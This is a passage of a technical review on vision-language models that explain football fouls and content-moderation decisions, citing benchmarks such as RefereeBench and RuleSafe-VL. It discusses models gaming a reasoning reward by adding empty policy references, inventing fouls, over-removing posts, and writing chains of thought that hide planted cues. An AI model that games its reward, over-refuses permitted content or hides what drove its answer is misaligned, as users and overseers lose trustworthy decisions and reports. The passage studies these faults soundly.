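For a team starting now, a sensible first step is to try a current general VLM and use a small trained classifier to check the VLM's decisions on red cards and non-fouls.

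### Reasons before the verdict

A general VLM can write its reasons before its decision. The third-placed team of 2025 prompted its model to reason step by step. For ambiguous questions, the 2026 winner also separated observation from judgement over several rounds of prompting and gave the model reference cases from a database.

For the late slide, the first prompt would contain only factual questions: where the defender came from, whether he touched the ball, what his boot hit and how fast he was moving. A second prompt would contain the answers, Law 12 and a request for a card decision. A VAR could then check each answer against the clip before reading the decision.

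Developers have to decide whether the second step also receives the video. If it receives only the written observations, nothing else can affect the verdict at that stage. A gesture by the referee in the last second of the clip then couldn't lead directly to a yellow card, but it could still do so indirectly by causing the first step to describe the tackle as faster.

Written observations also lose a lot of detail. Two tackles can both be described as late, fast and low when one is much more dangerous. Referees judge intensity by watching at normal speed, and the word "fast" is a poor substitute for that. If the second step keeps the video, it can use this detail, but then the verdict may again not depend on the written observations.

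Errors in the first step also carry over to the second. If the first step wrongly describes the defender as leaving the ground with both feet, sound reasoning in the second step will lead to a red card. In X-VARS, the classifier produced its label independently of the text, so a mismatch between the label and the text could be a sign of an error. Neither competition result shows how much the order matters, because both teams combined it with several other changes.

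### The rule in the prompt

The prompt can contain the rule, so when IFAB changes Law 12, someone only has to edit the prompt. X-VARS would need new answers from referees, and would keep explaining decisions under the old law until it had them. The advantage is even larger for content platforms, which revise their policies often and may have different rules for each community. An explanation can also cite the wording that the decision relied on, so readers can check the decision against the rule.

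Law 12 sets no threshold for "reckless", so a VLM that reads it will use one that nobody chose, which it picked up in training from match reports, forum arguments and old rulebooks.

The third-placed team seems to have recognised the problem. Besides summaries of IFAB's rules, its prompt included the frequency of each label in the dataset and selected examples in text form. These statistics and examples describe how one referee had applied the law. A league could use its own panel's verdicts instead, including the split ones. However, a model given statistics showing that most fouls get no card may lean towards that answer when the picture is unclear, and then justify it with details that are not visible.

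### Rewarding reasons that follow the policy

Developers can also train a VLM to reason the way they want. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) and *BLM-Guard* (2026), both for content moderation, do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. GuardReasoner-VL's reward covers the correctness of the verdict, the format and the length. BLM-Guard also rewards reasoning that follows the policy.

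Suppose a policy allows violent images that people post to condemn violence. A user posts a photograph of a bombed street with a short, bitter caption, and the answer key lists the post as allowed. The model writes four answers. For this example, the reward is one point for the correct verdict plus up to half a point for reasoning that applies the policy.

| Answer | Verdict | Reasoning | Reward |
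|---|---|---|---|
| A | Allow | The caption condemns the attack | 1.5 |
| B | Allow | The image is not very graphic | 1.0 |
| C | Remove | The caption could also be mocking the victims | 0.5 |
| D | Remove | The image shows blood | 0.0 |

A common training method makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average, here 0.75, and less likely if it is below. Answer A gets the largest increase, as it should. Answer B also becomes more likely, although it ignores the exception that decides the case, while Answer C addresses the exception and becomes less likely. If two in five moderators would also have removed the post, training has discouraged a defensible answer with better reasons than B's.

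Giving the reasoning more weight would correct this case. But another model, usually a language model, has to score the reasoning, and the VLM will learn to write whatever scores highly. If the scorer gives higher scores to reasoning that refers to the policy, the VLM will add more references, whether or not they had anything to do with the verdict. The other remedy is to reward verdicts in proportion to the share of moderators who chose them, so that removing this post would earn 0.4 rather than 0. That requires several judgements for each training example, which most datasets lack.

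### Concepts and an explicit rule

All of these designs leave the final decision to a neural network. A developer can instead use the network only to detect a fixed set of concepts, such as "touched the ball first" or "both feet off the ground", and compute the decision from them with a written rule. Concept bottleneck models are an established way to do the detection step. They predict a label only through a layer of named concepts, so a person can correct one concept and see how the label changes. But they usually learn from data how to combine the concepts, rather than using a rule written by an expert.

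Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, do use rules written by experts, though to explain decisions rather than to make them. In their framework, FLUENT, an ordinary classifier labels the image and separate detectors report which concepts are present. FLUENT then looks for the expert's rule that best fits these outputs, allowing for how often each detector is wrong. Each rule r belongs to one class and gets the score

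w(r) = P(predicted label | class of r) × Σ ∏ P(detector's output for i | true state of i) × P(true state of i)

The product runs over the concepts i that the rule mentions, and the sum runs over all combinations of true states that satisfy the rule. FLUENT divides each rule's score by the total for all rules and shows the rule with the largest share.

A football version with one concept shows how this works. Suppose one rule says that a fast late tackle is a yellow card and the other that a slow one is no card. The classifier says "yellow card" and the speed detector says "slow". All of the following rates are invented. The classifier says "yellow" for 70% of true yellow-card fouls and 20% of no-card fouls. The detector says "slow" for 40% of fast tackles and 80% of slow ones. Thirty per cent of late tackles are fast. Then

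- the yellow-card rule scores 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.084
- the no-card rule scores 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.112

FLUENT would show the no-card rule, with a share of 57%, next to the classifier's label of yellow card. This mismatch is a useful warning that the concepts and the classifier support different decisions, even though it looks absurd. Mirhaji and colleagues say that the selected rule interprets the evidence in an expert's terms and does not reconstruct how the classifier reached its label.

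The FLUENT experiments used 12 pretrained vision models on synthetic images and photographs of bees. On the synthetic images, a system could make accurate decisions without reliably finding the right rules to explain them. Two variants of the same model both labelled more than 94% of the images correctly, but FLUENT found the right rule for 93.7% of images with one variant and 54.0% with the other. The second variant's concept detectors were right only 57% of the time, not far above guessing.

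The rules improved some decisions and made others worse. With one weak classifier, the label that followed from the selected rule was right for 85.3% of the synthetic images, while the classifier's own label was right for 39.0%. On the bee photographs, the rule's label was less accurate than the classifier's for all 12 models, by 1.5 to 21.8 points. Mirhaji and colleagues suggest that features can be hidden or hard to see in field photographs. The bee results are weak evidence either way, because the experimenters assumed that every bee in a group showed the features in the group's rule and did not check each picture.

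Bees also suit this method much better than fouls do. FLUENT assumes that exactly one rule is true of every image. An expert can list the features that distinguish a green metallic sweat bee, but nobody has a formula for "disregard". A league could write one, for instance that a tackle is reckless if it is late, fast and hits the opponent above the boot. That would make decisions more consistent and let anyone check the explanations line by line, but it would also replace IFAB's standard with a narrower rule that misses dangerous tackles that are low and slow. The method fits better where the law already lists facts, such as the direction of a lunge or the use of one or both legs. A referee or a VLM would then judge the rest.

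### Precedents in place of reasons

A system can also leave the verdict to the referee and show how others judged similar fouls. *SoccerNet-FoulRet* proposes this because VLMs that issue verdicts can be overconfident and describe things that never happened. A retrieved clip at least shows a real foul. The referee can also see when similar fouls received different cards, which a single verdict with a fluent explanation would hide.

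The benchmark has 693 fouls as queries and an archive of 2,916 others. For each query, an annotator reviewed up to five candidates and approved the relevant precedents, about four on average. A relevant precedent had to resemble the query in physical mechanics, severity and tactical context, so a tackle in midfield would not match the same tackle in front of an open goal.

Current systems are poor at retrieving precedents. The best one placed an approved precedent among its first ten results for 4.62% of queries, compared with 1.35% for a random order. These figures understate performance because the annotator reviewed only five candidates per query, so a good precedent among the others counts as a miss. But the systems also struggled when a match only required the same labels, which cover the whole archive. The best system's first result showed the same type of foul for 37.5% of queries,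 compared with 24.9% by chance, and matched on type, offence and severity for 17.1%, compared with 11.0% by chance.

One of the systems searched for precedents by comparing explanations. VARS labelled every foul, the system discarded past fouls whose labels differed from the query's, and X-VARS answered four questions about each of the remaining ones. The system then ranked them by how similar their answers were to the query's. Its first result was an approved precedent for 0.14% of queries, the same as chance. In one case, VARS labelled an elbow to the opponent as a "challenge", so the system discarded every useful precedent before X-VARS answered any questions. Explanations that sound like a referee's are evidently not detailed or accurate enough to tell one foul from another.

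Giving precedents to a VLM has not worked well either. The GPT-4o system in the 2025 competition received still frames and information about the five most similar past fouls. Its balanced accuracy on severity was 17.8%, below the 25% it would have scored by giving the same answer every time. Its developer blamed the quality of the information about past fouls, inconsistent retrieval and the prompt. A stronger model might do better with the same design, but it would still receive the same poor matches.

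Better retrieval would not settle who decides which fouls count as similar. *SoccerNet-FoulRet* reports a kappa of 0.238 between two annotators who judged 502 pairs of fouls. Both were co-authors rather than members of a panel of referees. A filter had already removed pairs with obvious differences, so agreement over the whole archive would be higher, but the hard cases that remained are the ones a referee would see. The annotators agreed on 76% for accepted precedents and only 46% for rejected ones, so one official may dismiss a clip that a colleague would cite.

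## Checking the explanation against the evidence and the rule

A VLM can describe a tackle wrongly, misapply Law 12, overlook an exception, or decide a case that the video does not settle. Each error needs a different check, so it helps to split an explanation into claims and test each one.

Take the VLM's explanation of the late slide, which called the challenge reckless. The yellow card depends on at least these claims:

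| Claim | What it concerns | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The boot arrived after the ball had gone | What happened | Step through the frames |
| The boot hit the opponent's ankle | What happened | Find the camera angle that shows the contact |
| The defender disregarded the danger | Which rule applies | Compare the speed and contact with Law 12, ideally with several referees |
| Nothing about the tackle calls for a different card | How the rules interact | Look for excessive force, which would make it a red |
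| The clip shows enough to decide | Whether the evidence suffices | Ask whether another angle could change the card |

The last two claims do not appear in the VLM's text. A checker has to add them because the verdict depends on both being true.

### From a paragraph to separate claims

A language model can do most of the splitting. The instructions in *IntroConformal* (2026), a paper on the factual accuracy of VLMs' answers about images, require each claim to state exactly one fact, make sense without the others and add nothing to the original text. The model must also drop evaluative claims that cannot be verified from the image alone and rewrite hedged claims as plain ones.

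Those last two instructions suit captions better than rulings. "He disregarded the danger" is an evaluative claim, but the card depends on it, so it should stay on the list and someone who knows Law 12 should check it. Hedges can matter too. If another player's leg hides the ball, "appears to miss the ball" is accurate because the evidence doesn't establish that he missed it.

The image can support a factual claim, contradict it or leave it undecided. Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, tested how well VLMs assign these three labels to 17,901 pairs of photographs and short statements. Having the models judge each fact separately and combining their answers with a fixed rule corrected 468 pairs they had mislabelled when judging the whole statement, but introduced errors in 644 they had labelled correctly. A fact can become ambiguous when separated from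 the rest of the statement. For example, "The boot hit the ankle" is hard to check in a clip with two collisions unless the checker knows which one the claim is about.

The models did better when they saw the separate facts together, but their best accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 75.4% for whole statements. The main benefit of splitting statements is therefore that it shows which claim failed. "Undecided" was the hardest label. Vethiappan and colleagues raised accuracy to 80.3% by training another classifier to combine twelve predictions for each pair, but it still recognised only 68% of the undecided pairs. They tested fairly small models on everyday photographs. Larger models may do better, but a tackle on video is also harder to check.

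The more claims an explanation makes, the more likely a checker is to misjudge at least one. If a checker is right about 90% of claims and its errors are independent, it will judge five claims all correctly only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A person with limited time should start with the claims that would change the card if they were false.

The wording of the question also matters. A checker who reads "The defender missed the ball" before watching the clip may accept it. The prompt that *SoccerNet-FoulRet* used with X-VARS contains more neutral questions, including "Did the defender touch the ball?" and "Where was the point of contact?" A person or a second model could answer these from the clip and only then compare the answers with the explanation. The prompt also asks whether the defender intended to play the ball, which is less suitable because no frame can show an intention.

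### Events and reasons in RefereeBench

RefereeBench tests several of these claims separately. Xu and colleagues collected 925 clips from 11 sports, and about 30 certified referees worked on the questions. Each clip has seven questions, for a total of 6,475, covering whether there was a foul, its type, the reason it was a foul, the penalty, the reason for the penalty, the players involved and the moment it happened. The models choose from three options on the first question and four on the rest, so the test measures whether a model can recognise a good reason, which is probably easier than writing one.

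These are the scores of some of the 11 models in the main comparison, in per cent:

| Model | Foul or not | Type of foul and penalty | Reasons | Players | Moment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 92.5 | 53.4 | 50.7 | 76.8 | 50.1 | 61.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.2 | 58.8 | 53.1 | 79.2 | 46.8 | 60.6 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 71.0 | 57.9 | 53.0 | 78.6 | 48.8 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 64.2 | 56.6 | 47.8 | 72.6 | 38.1 | 54.8 |
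| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 65.4 | 45.4 | 42.5 | 59.1 | 33.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.8 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 67.4 | 39.0 | 47.1 |

The strongest models could usually tell who was involved, but they chose the right reason only about half the time and located the right moment no more often. Guessing would give 25% accuracy on both. The answers seem hard to guess from the questions alone. Xu and colleagues tested the questions on Gemini-3-Flash without the video, revised those it could answer, and report a text-only accuracy below 30%.

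A high score in the "foul or not" column is weak evidence that a model can recognise fouls. Xu and colleagues call these clips the positive set, so presumably nearly all of them contain an offence, and a model that always answered "yes" would score close to 100%. Doubao leads overall only because of this question. On the other six questions, it averages 55.8% and Gemini-3-Flash averages 58.3%.

The published scores also don't show how often a model got both a decision and its reason right. Gemini-3-Flash chose the right penalty for 60.3% of clips and the right reason for the penalty for 55.6%, so both answers could have been right for anywhere from 15.9% to 55.6% of clips. The actual joint figure would be more useful for judging explanations than either separate score.

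Football was one of the easier sports. On roughly 80 clips, Gemini-3-Flash chose the right type of foul for 90%, the right reason for the foul for 82%, the right penalty for 78% and the right reason for the penalty for 68%. Its average over these four questions was 80%, compared with 28% for water polo. The model did worst on the reason for the penalty, which is the question closest to why the late slide deserves a yellow card, although the 68% has a margin of error of about ten points.

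Some errors may come from the frames the models received. Gemini-3-Flash received one frame per second, so if a boot touches an ankle for a fifth of a second, there is a one-in-five chance that a frame shows the contact. Doubao received 92 frames per clip, about two and a half per second for a clip of average length, and had the best score for locating the moment. But more frames alone are not enough, since Claude-4.5-Sonnet received 100 frames and scored only 33.3%.

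Gaps in rule knowledge account for other errors. Xu and colleagues tested models on 2,684 written questions from referee exams, with no video. Gemini-3-Flash answered 69.3% correctly and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 53.7%. A written exam like this is an easy first test to run on any model that is supposed to explain decisions, because better video won't fix the explanations of a model that fails it.

### False alarms and leading questions

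A model that is good at explaining fouls might also explain fouls that never happened. To test this, Xu and colleagues collected 20 clips without an offence for each sport and asked two models about them. Every question included a correct option such as "no foul" or "no penalty". The suggestive versions of the questions used wording that pointed towards an offence. The table shows how often each model wrongly reported an offence.

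| Question | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a foul? | 37.7% | 12.7% |
| Which type of foul? Neutral wording | 63.6% | 41.6% |
| Which type of foul? Suggestive wording | 76.8% | 60.4% |
| Which penalty? Neutral wording | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| Which penalty? Suggestive wording | 76.8% | 74.9% |

Gemini-3-Flash reported a foul in more than a third of the clean clips, but it also found more of the real fouls than Qwen3-VL-8B did (74.2% against 50.8%). If every answer on a clean clip that was not a false alarm counts as correct, the balanced accuracy is about 68% for Gemini-3-Flash and 69% for Qwen3-VL-8B. On this question, the two models were about equally good at telling fouls from fair play, and Gemini-3-Flash reported fouls more often.

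This matters more when most challenges are fair. If ten of 100 challenges were fouls, Gemini-3-Flash would flag about seven of them and 34 of the 90 fair challenges at these rates, so more than four in five of its alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate could well be lower in ordinary play, because Xu and colleagues found the clean clips, like the others, by searching the commentary for refereeing terms. Many of the clean clips were probably incidents that looked enough like fouls for a commentator to mention one.

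Gemini-3-Flash's error rate rose from 37.7% when it was asked whether there was a foul to 63.6% when it was asked what type of foul it was, even with neutral wording. Suggestive wording raised it to 76.8%. If these questions had four options with one correct answer, as in the main test, random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, so the model would have done no better than chance on the suggestive version.

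The same problem affects requests for explanations, because "Why was this a foul?" assumes that it was one. In the false-alarm test, Gemini-3-Flash sometimes justified its answers with events that did not occur. After an ordinary body check, for example, it described a penalty signal that the referee never gave. Even the X-VARS question "What card would you give? Why?" hints that a card is deserved. It would be safer to first ask whether there was an offence, with "no" and "not sure" as options, and only then ask for a reason. Tests of explanations should also include fair challenges and report how often the system invents a foul, which a test set of only fouls cannot reveal.

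### What the soundtrack adds

In the results so far, the models saw frames without sound. Xu and colleagues also gave two models the original video files with audio. Gemini-3-Flash improved from 60.6% to 76.5% overall, and Qwen3-Omni from 49.0% to 65.7%. Gemini-3-Flash's gains differed a lot between questions:

| Gemini-3-Flash | Frames only | Video file with audio |
|---|---|---|
| Foul or not | 74.2% | 96.8% |
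| Type of foul and penalty | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Reasons | 53.1% | 68.5% |
| Players | 79.2% | 81.8% |
| Moment | 46.8% | 64.3% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that sound provides meaningful evidence. Sound can help, since a microphone may pick up a contact that the camera misses, but it can also reveal the answer. A whistle shows that the referee stopped play and roughly when, and a commentator may name the foul, the penalty and the reason. Every clip is in the collection because the commentary around it contained a refereeing term such as "foul" or "penalty", so many of the soundtracks probably still contain one.

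The gains fit this explanation. The model improved most on whether there was a foul and which kind, which commentators often mention, and hardly at all on who was involved. This isn't proof, because the model already did well on the players and had less room to improve there. Switching from sampled frames to a video file may also have changed the pictures the model received, so sound might not account for the whole gain.

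Xu and colleagues warn that broadcast footage contains shortcuts, including commentary and referees' gestures. Gestures are also visible in the frames, so even the 60.6% may overstate how well Gemini-3-Flash judges the incident itself.

A few simple comparisons would separate these effects. Researchers could remove the speech but keep the sounds from the pitch, or end each clip just before the whistle. They could also dub in commentary that names a different foul, a planted cue that can also test faithfulness. If the model's reasons followed the new commentary, a league could infer very little from the audio gain about how well the model understands tackles, and the model would have no commentary to use in an amateur match.

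### How rules interact

An explanation that gets every event right can still fail by combining the rules wrongly. Content moderation is a better place to study this than Law 12 because platform policies contain many exceptions and conditions. *RuleSafe-VL* breaks the public policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 "atomic" rules, each a single checkable condition, and 92 relations between them. The test applies these rules to 2,166 image-text pairs covering nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury.

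An invented policy can illustrate the four types of relation. It has five rules:

1. Images of severe injuries are not allowed.
2. Such images are allowed if the user posts them to inform people or to condemn violence.
3. In spaces for children, the ban also covers images of minor injuries.
4. If a post shows an identifiable victim, it must not mock that person.
5. Posts must not advertise weapons.

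| Relation | Meaning | In the invented policy |
|---|---|---|
| Override | One rule replaces the normal effect of another | Condemning violence lifts the ban on severe injuries |
| Threshold | One rule changes how strict another is | An audience of children lowers the severity at which the ban starts |
| Gating | One condition must hold before another rule applies | The ban on mockery applies only if there is an identifiable victim |
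| Independent | Both rules can matter, but neither affects the other | The ban on weapon adverts and the ban on severe injuries |

A model that treats an override as an independent rule will remove a news photograph because it shows a severe injury. Its explanation will still describe the picture accurately and cite a real rule. In 30 of the 31 overrides in *RuleSafe-VL*, the purpose of a post changes the effect of a rule about its content. Most threshold relations involve the setting, such as the audience.

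### One post in four steps

Suppose a user posts a photograph of a man with a deep leg wound on a stretcher in a street covered with rubble, captioned "Market Street, 9 a.m." A VLM allows the post under the invented policy and explains: "The photo shows a man with a severe leg wound after a bombing. The user is sharing it to condemn the attack, so the exception applies."

The photograph supports the claim about the severe wound, but it doesn't establish that there was a bombing, because a gas explosion could produce the same rubble. Nothing in the photograph or the caption indicates that the user condemns anything.

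The next step is to find the rules whose conditions are met. The *RuleSafe-VL* worksheet has annotators record the visible evidence before choosing any label, which makes it harder to pick a verdict and then look for support. A rule about purpose counts as active only if the post contains an explicit cue. The ban on severe injuries is therefore active and the exception is not. If the man's face is visible, he may be identifiable, but the caption does not mock him. There are no weapon adverts, and the audience is unknown.

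The VLM is right about how the rules interact. If the user did post the photograph to condemn an attack, that purpose would override the ban.

The evidence isn't sufficient to decide this case. The user may be reporting news or may enjoy shocking people, and the policy treats these differently. The case is therefore underdetermined, meaning that missing information could change the outcome under the rule. The VLM assumed the user's purpose, so even if its verdict is correct, its explanation takes for granted what it needed to establish. A better answer would be that the wound falls under the ban, that the post is allowed only if the user meant to inform or condemn, and that the caption doesn't show which. A moderator would then know to check the user's other posts or the surrounding thread.

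A last test is to supply the missing fact and see whether the verdict changes. The VLM should allow the photograph in a public-information post for adults and remove it if the user has no such purpose. A model that removes both versions isn't applying the exception, and one that allows both isn't applying the ban.

### Models compared with experts

*RuleSafe-VL* scores these steps separately. The table compares the best score among ten models on each measure with the average score of two trained experts. The first four rows are macro-F1 scores, and the last is the percentage of cases in which every version of the post received the right verdict.

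| Step | Best model | Its score | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rules that the post activates | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules interact | Gemini 3.1 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Judge whether the evidence suffices | Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the missing context is supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Decide correctly in every context for a post | Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.4 | 84.2 |

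The experts worked on a sample of 450 cases, so the comparison is not exact, but sampling can't explain a gap of more than 20 points on every measure. The experts' advantage also reflects more than shared taste, since two annotators who classified the relations independently reached a kappa of 0.76, whereas the referees who judged the severity of fouls averaged 0.213. Judging how the rules of a written policy interact is apparently much less subjective than judging whether a tackle was reckless.

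The last row is the most relevant to explanations. A model deciding at random would get both versions of a post right a quarter of the time, and all three versions an eighth of the time. The best model managed about a third, so it must have reached many of its correct verdicts on single versions without applying the rule consistently.

Some models defaulted to removal. InternVL3.5-8B correctly judged 99.5% of the posts that violated the policy in the supplied context but only 22.4% of those that complied, so it would look very reliable in a test made up mostly of violations. The larger commercial models were more balanced, but even the best of them on posts with a public-safety purpose, Claude Opus 4.6, got only 51.8% of those posts right.

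Specialised training for moderation did not help with rule structure. LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained to recognise unsafe images, scored highest of all the models on rules about content (83.7) but scored 4.7 on relations. Such a model may detect injuries well, but its explanation of a removal would probably mention the injury and leave out the exception.

The test contains only 92 relations, 13 of them gating relations, so one or two answers can change the score for a single type a lot. GPT-5.5 and Claude-4.6 also helped label the posts, each judging every post twice. Experts reviewed the posts on which the four judgements differed, but audited only a random 300 of the unanimous ones. Errors that both models share could therefore remain in the labels and would favour these and closely related models.

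### Cases with too little evidence

More than half of the cases in *RuleSafe-VL*, 1,248 of 2,166, are underdetermined by design. A model should defer on these, which means that it passes the decision on or asks for the missing information. The overall scores hide two opposite faults. The following figures are averages over the three policy areas:

| Model | Decidable cases recognised | Underdetermined cases recognised |
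|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 91% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53% | 78% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36% | 91% |

Gemini 3.1 called almost everything decidable. A program that ignored the posts and answered "decidable" at random 91% of the time would score 91% on decidable cases and 9% on undecidable ones, so the model's answers contained essentially no information about whether the evidence was sufficient. InternVL3.5-8B erred in the other direction and would send most of the clear cases to a moderator, which is safer but saves little work.

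The prompt may have contributed to the low figures in the right-hand column, because it instructs the model not to answer "underdetermined" merely because some information could theoretically be missing. The instruction is sensible, since some information is always missing, but the larger models may have applied it too broadly. A platform that wants a model to defer should try several wordings and measure both rates for each.

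Several models did better without the image. GPT-5.4 scored 68.0 on judging sufficiency with the text alone and 51.7 with text and image. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the correct answer can change when the image is missing. Still, the result suggests that the model relied mainly on cues in the text. For such a model, an explanation that refers to the photograph would be misleading.

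Football has underdetermined cases too. If a teammate's body hides the contact, the clip may fit both a harmless slide and a boot on the ankle, and the VAR needs another camera angle. More footage won't help when everyone can see the tackle clearly but referees split 60 to 40. In that case, the explanation should state that both cards are defensible and identify where referees disagree. If the model answers "not sure" in both cases, the VAR doesn't know what to do next.

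Developers often decide when to defer by setting a threshold on the model's confidence. Let a wrong decision cost C and a human review cost R. If the model is right with probability p, the expected cost of letting it decide is (1 − p) × C, so it should decide only if

p > 1 − R / C

If a wrong decision is ten times as bad as a review, the threshold is 0.9. This works only if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) tested multimodal models on 45 datasets. It found that changes in visual layout, accompanying text or dataset can raise the error rate among the cases a model decides itself, even when the match between its average confidence and its accuracy looks unchanged. It recommends rechecking thresholds whenever the inputs change. For example, a threshold that a league sets using top-division footage from many cameras may not hold for a youth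 match filmed with one.

A confidence threshold also doesn't show why the model's confidence is low. If referees split 60 to 40 on a tackle, a well-calibrated model can be at most 60% confident that its answer matches a randomly chosen referee's. A 90% threshold will therefore send every such tackle to a human who has no better way to settle it.

### Supplying the rule

In *RuleSafe-VL*, putting the rules in the prompt helped models very little in judging sufficiency. Adding the atomic rules and their relations raised InternVL3.5-8B's score by 5.5 points, the largest gain, and Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.4, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8. Prompting the models to consider separate conditions and how they interact helped even less, with a largest gain of 2.2 points and a 4.4-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6.

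Retrieval from rulebooks did not help in RefereeBench either. Xu and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash passages from each sport's official rules when it answered the questions on types and reasons. Its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 53.9% with their own retrieval method and to 51.0% with a general one, although the general method seems to have run on fewer clips. In football, it fell from 80% to 77% and 71%, respectively. They suggest that the correct rule doesn't help if the model has misperceived the event, and that when a clip is unclear, the rule text may lead the model to assume the clip shows what the rule describes. Four prompt styles, tested on six sports, produced scores between 55.5% and 57.9%.

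Meng, Song and colleagues (2026) report better results in *SoccerRef-Agents*, which describes a football system in which several cooperating models retrieve passages from the Laws of the Game and classic cases. They report that it clearly outperformed general VLMs in both decisions and explanations on a benchmark with 600 foul clips and over 1,200 theory questions. But comparing a whole system with a general model doesn't show how much of the gain comes from retrieval.

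The clearest evidence that rule text can help comes from content moderation. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave VLMs varying amounts of the platform's policy. Given only each label's name and a short description, the models flagged far too many posts. Detailed rules on what each label covers and excludes roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 scores by up to 25%.

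These results are compatible because the models in each test had different problems. On Bluesky, they lacked the platform's boundaries between allowed and prohibited content, which the detailed policy supplied. But a model can't determine from policy text whether a boot hit an ankle or whether a caption reveals its author's purpose. Before adding more rule text, a developer should find out which kind of claim the model gets wrong. If its errors are mostly about events, it is better to work on camera angles and frame rates.

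### Newer models and the choice of rule

Both tests cover models that already have successors. RefereeBench appeared in April 2026, and its main comparison includes GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and four smaller open models. RuleSafe-VL followed in May with Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and a GPT model labelled 5.4 in the main results but 5.5, with the same score, in one breakdown. Its other seven models have at most eight billion parameters. The gaps between models and human experts may have narrowed since, so a team choosing a model now would have to run the tests again.

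Majumdar and colleagues tested newer versions, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, but on whether posts violate a policy, not on the separate steps. Their random sample reflects normal traffic, in which only 2.7% of posts were unsafe. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the unsafe posts, and 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. GPT-5.6 found 58%, and only 31% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. The sample had fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so a few different answers would change these figures noticeably. None of the four models they compared in detail wrongly flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations, but such posts are much easier to judge than a hard but fair tackle.

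They also divided the policy into 177 rules and had models justify their decisions with excerpts from it, which is a direct way to check which rule an explanation relies on. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, each left about half of the rules uncited, though many of those rules may not have been relevant to the posts. The models cited similar rules when they chose the same label and quite different ones when they disagreed. For example, for a crude insult aimed at Christ, Gemma 4 cited religious intolerance and Qwen3.5 cited rudeness.

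Two of the researchers then independently judged which model's decision had better support in the policy. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.25. In disputes over whether a post was rude or harmless, they agreed on the better-supported answer in 60% of cases but on the better decision in only 40%. A checker can confirm that a quoted rule exists and that the post contains what the rule describes. But the choice of rule may be as open to dispute as the decision itself, so it also needs several judges.

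## Testing whether the explanation reflects what drove the decision

Two VLMs can give the late slide a yellow card and write identical explanations, even if one responded to the speed of the slide and the other to the referee reaching for his pocket. Readers can't tell from the explanation which cue each model used.

Evidence that an explanation is faithful has to come from outside its text. Anyone who can run the model can change its input and compare the verdicts. With enough cases, a tester can also ask the model to state a rule and check whether its decisions follow that rule. Other methods need the model's word probabilities or internal activations, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide.

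| Test | What the tester needs | Sign of an unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | Versions of a clip with and without something irrelevant | The cue changes the verdict, and the explanation doesn't mention it |
| Changed reasons | Versions that differ in something relevant | The explanation cites a reason that makes no difference to the verdict |
| Stated rule | A rule from the model and many decisions | The decisions break the rule |
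| Attribution | Word probabilities or internal activations | Different parts of the input drive the verdict and the explanation |

### Planting a cue

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, planted cues in 100 questions about photographs. Each photograph had a red box around one object and a blue box around another, and the model had to choose which object was closer to the camera. The cues came in matching pairs:

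| | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Open hint | A sentence states which option is correct | The same hint appears on the picture |
| Marking | Asterisks surround one option | One object has a thicker box |
| Position | The options swap places | The objects swap left and right |

Every question had two versions, one with the cue pointing to the right answer and one with it pointing to a wrong answer. If a model got the first version right and the second wrong, its answer had followed the cue. Another model, GPT-4.1, then sorted the chains of thought into those where the model relied on the cue at least partly, those where it mentioned the cue but discarded it, and those where it never mentioned the cue. Balasubramanian and colleagues count only the first group as faithful, because reasoning that dismisses a cue and still arrives at the answer it points to is misleading too. They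 analysed only cues that had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

They tested 12 VLMs. Six were ordinary instruction-following models from the Llama, Qwen and InternVL families, and two, LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1, had learned from written examples of reasoning. These eight practically never acknowledged the cues, regardless of how much the cues lowered their accuracy. The other four (QVQ-72B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini) were trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and they acknowledged cues much more often, especially explicit hints in the text. They acknowledged image cues less often, and hardly ever mentioned a thicker box or the left-right position of the objects.

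Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models' explanations include the cues that seem reasonable to use. A person might openly follow a hint, but nobody would defend choosing an object because its outline is thick. They have no theory to explain the difference, but if they are right, the cues left out are the ones a league would most want to know about. A VLM's explanation might mention that a commentator called the tackle reckless, but probably not that the defender's team was wearing red.

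The same models also classified photographs with cues that nobody had planted. Water birds usually appear in front of water, and blond hair is more common among the women than the men in a well-known set of celebrity portraits. The ranges cover all 12 models:

| | Water bird or land bird | Blond or not |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Background | Gender |
| Accuracy when the cue fits the answer | 72–98% | 81–94% |
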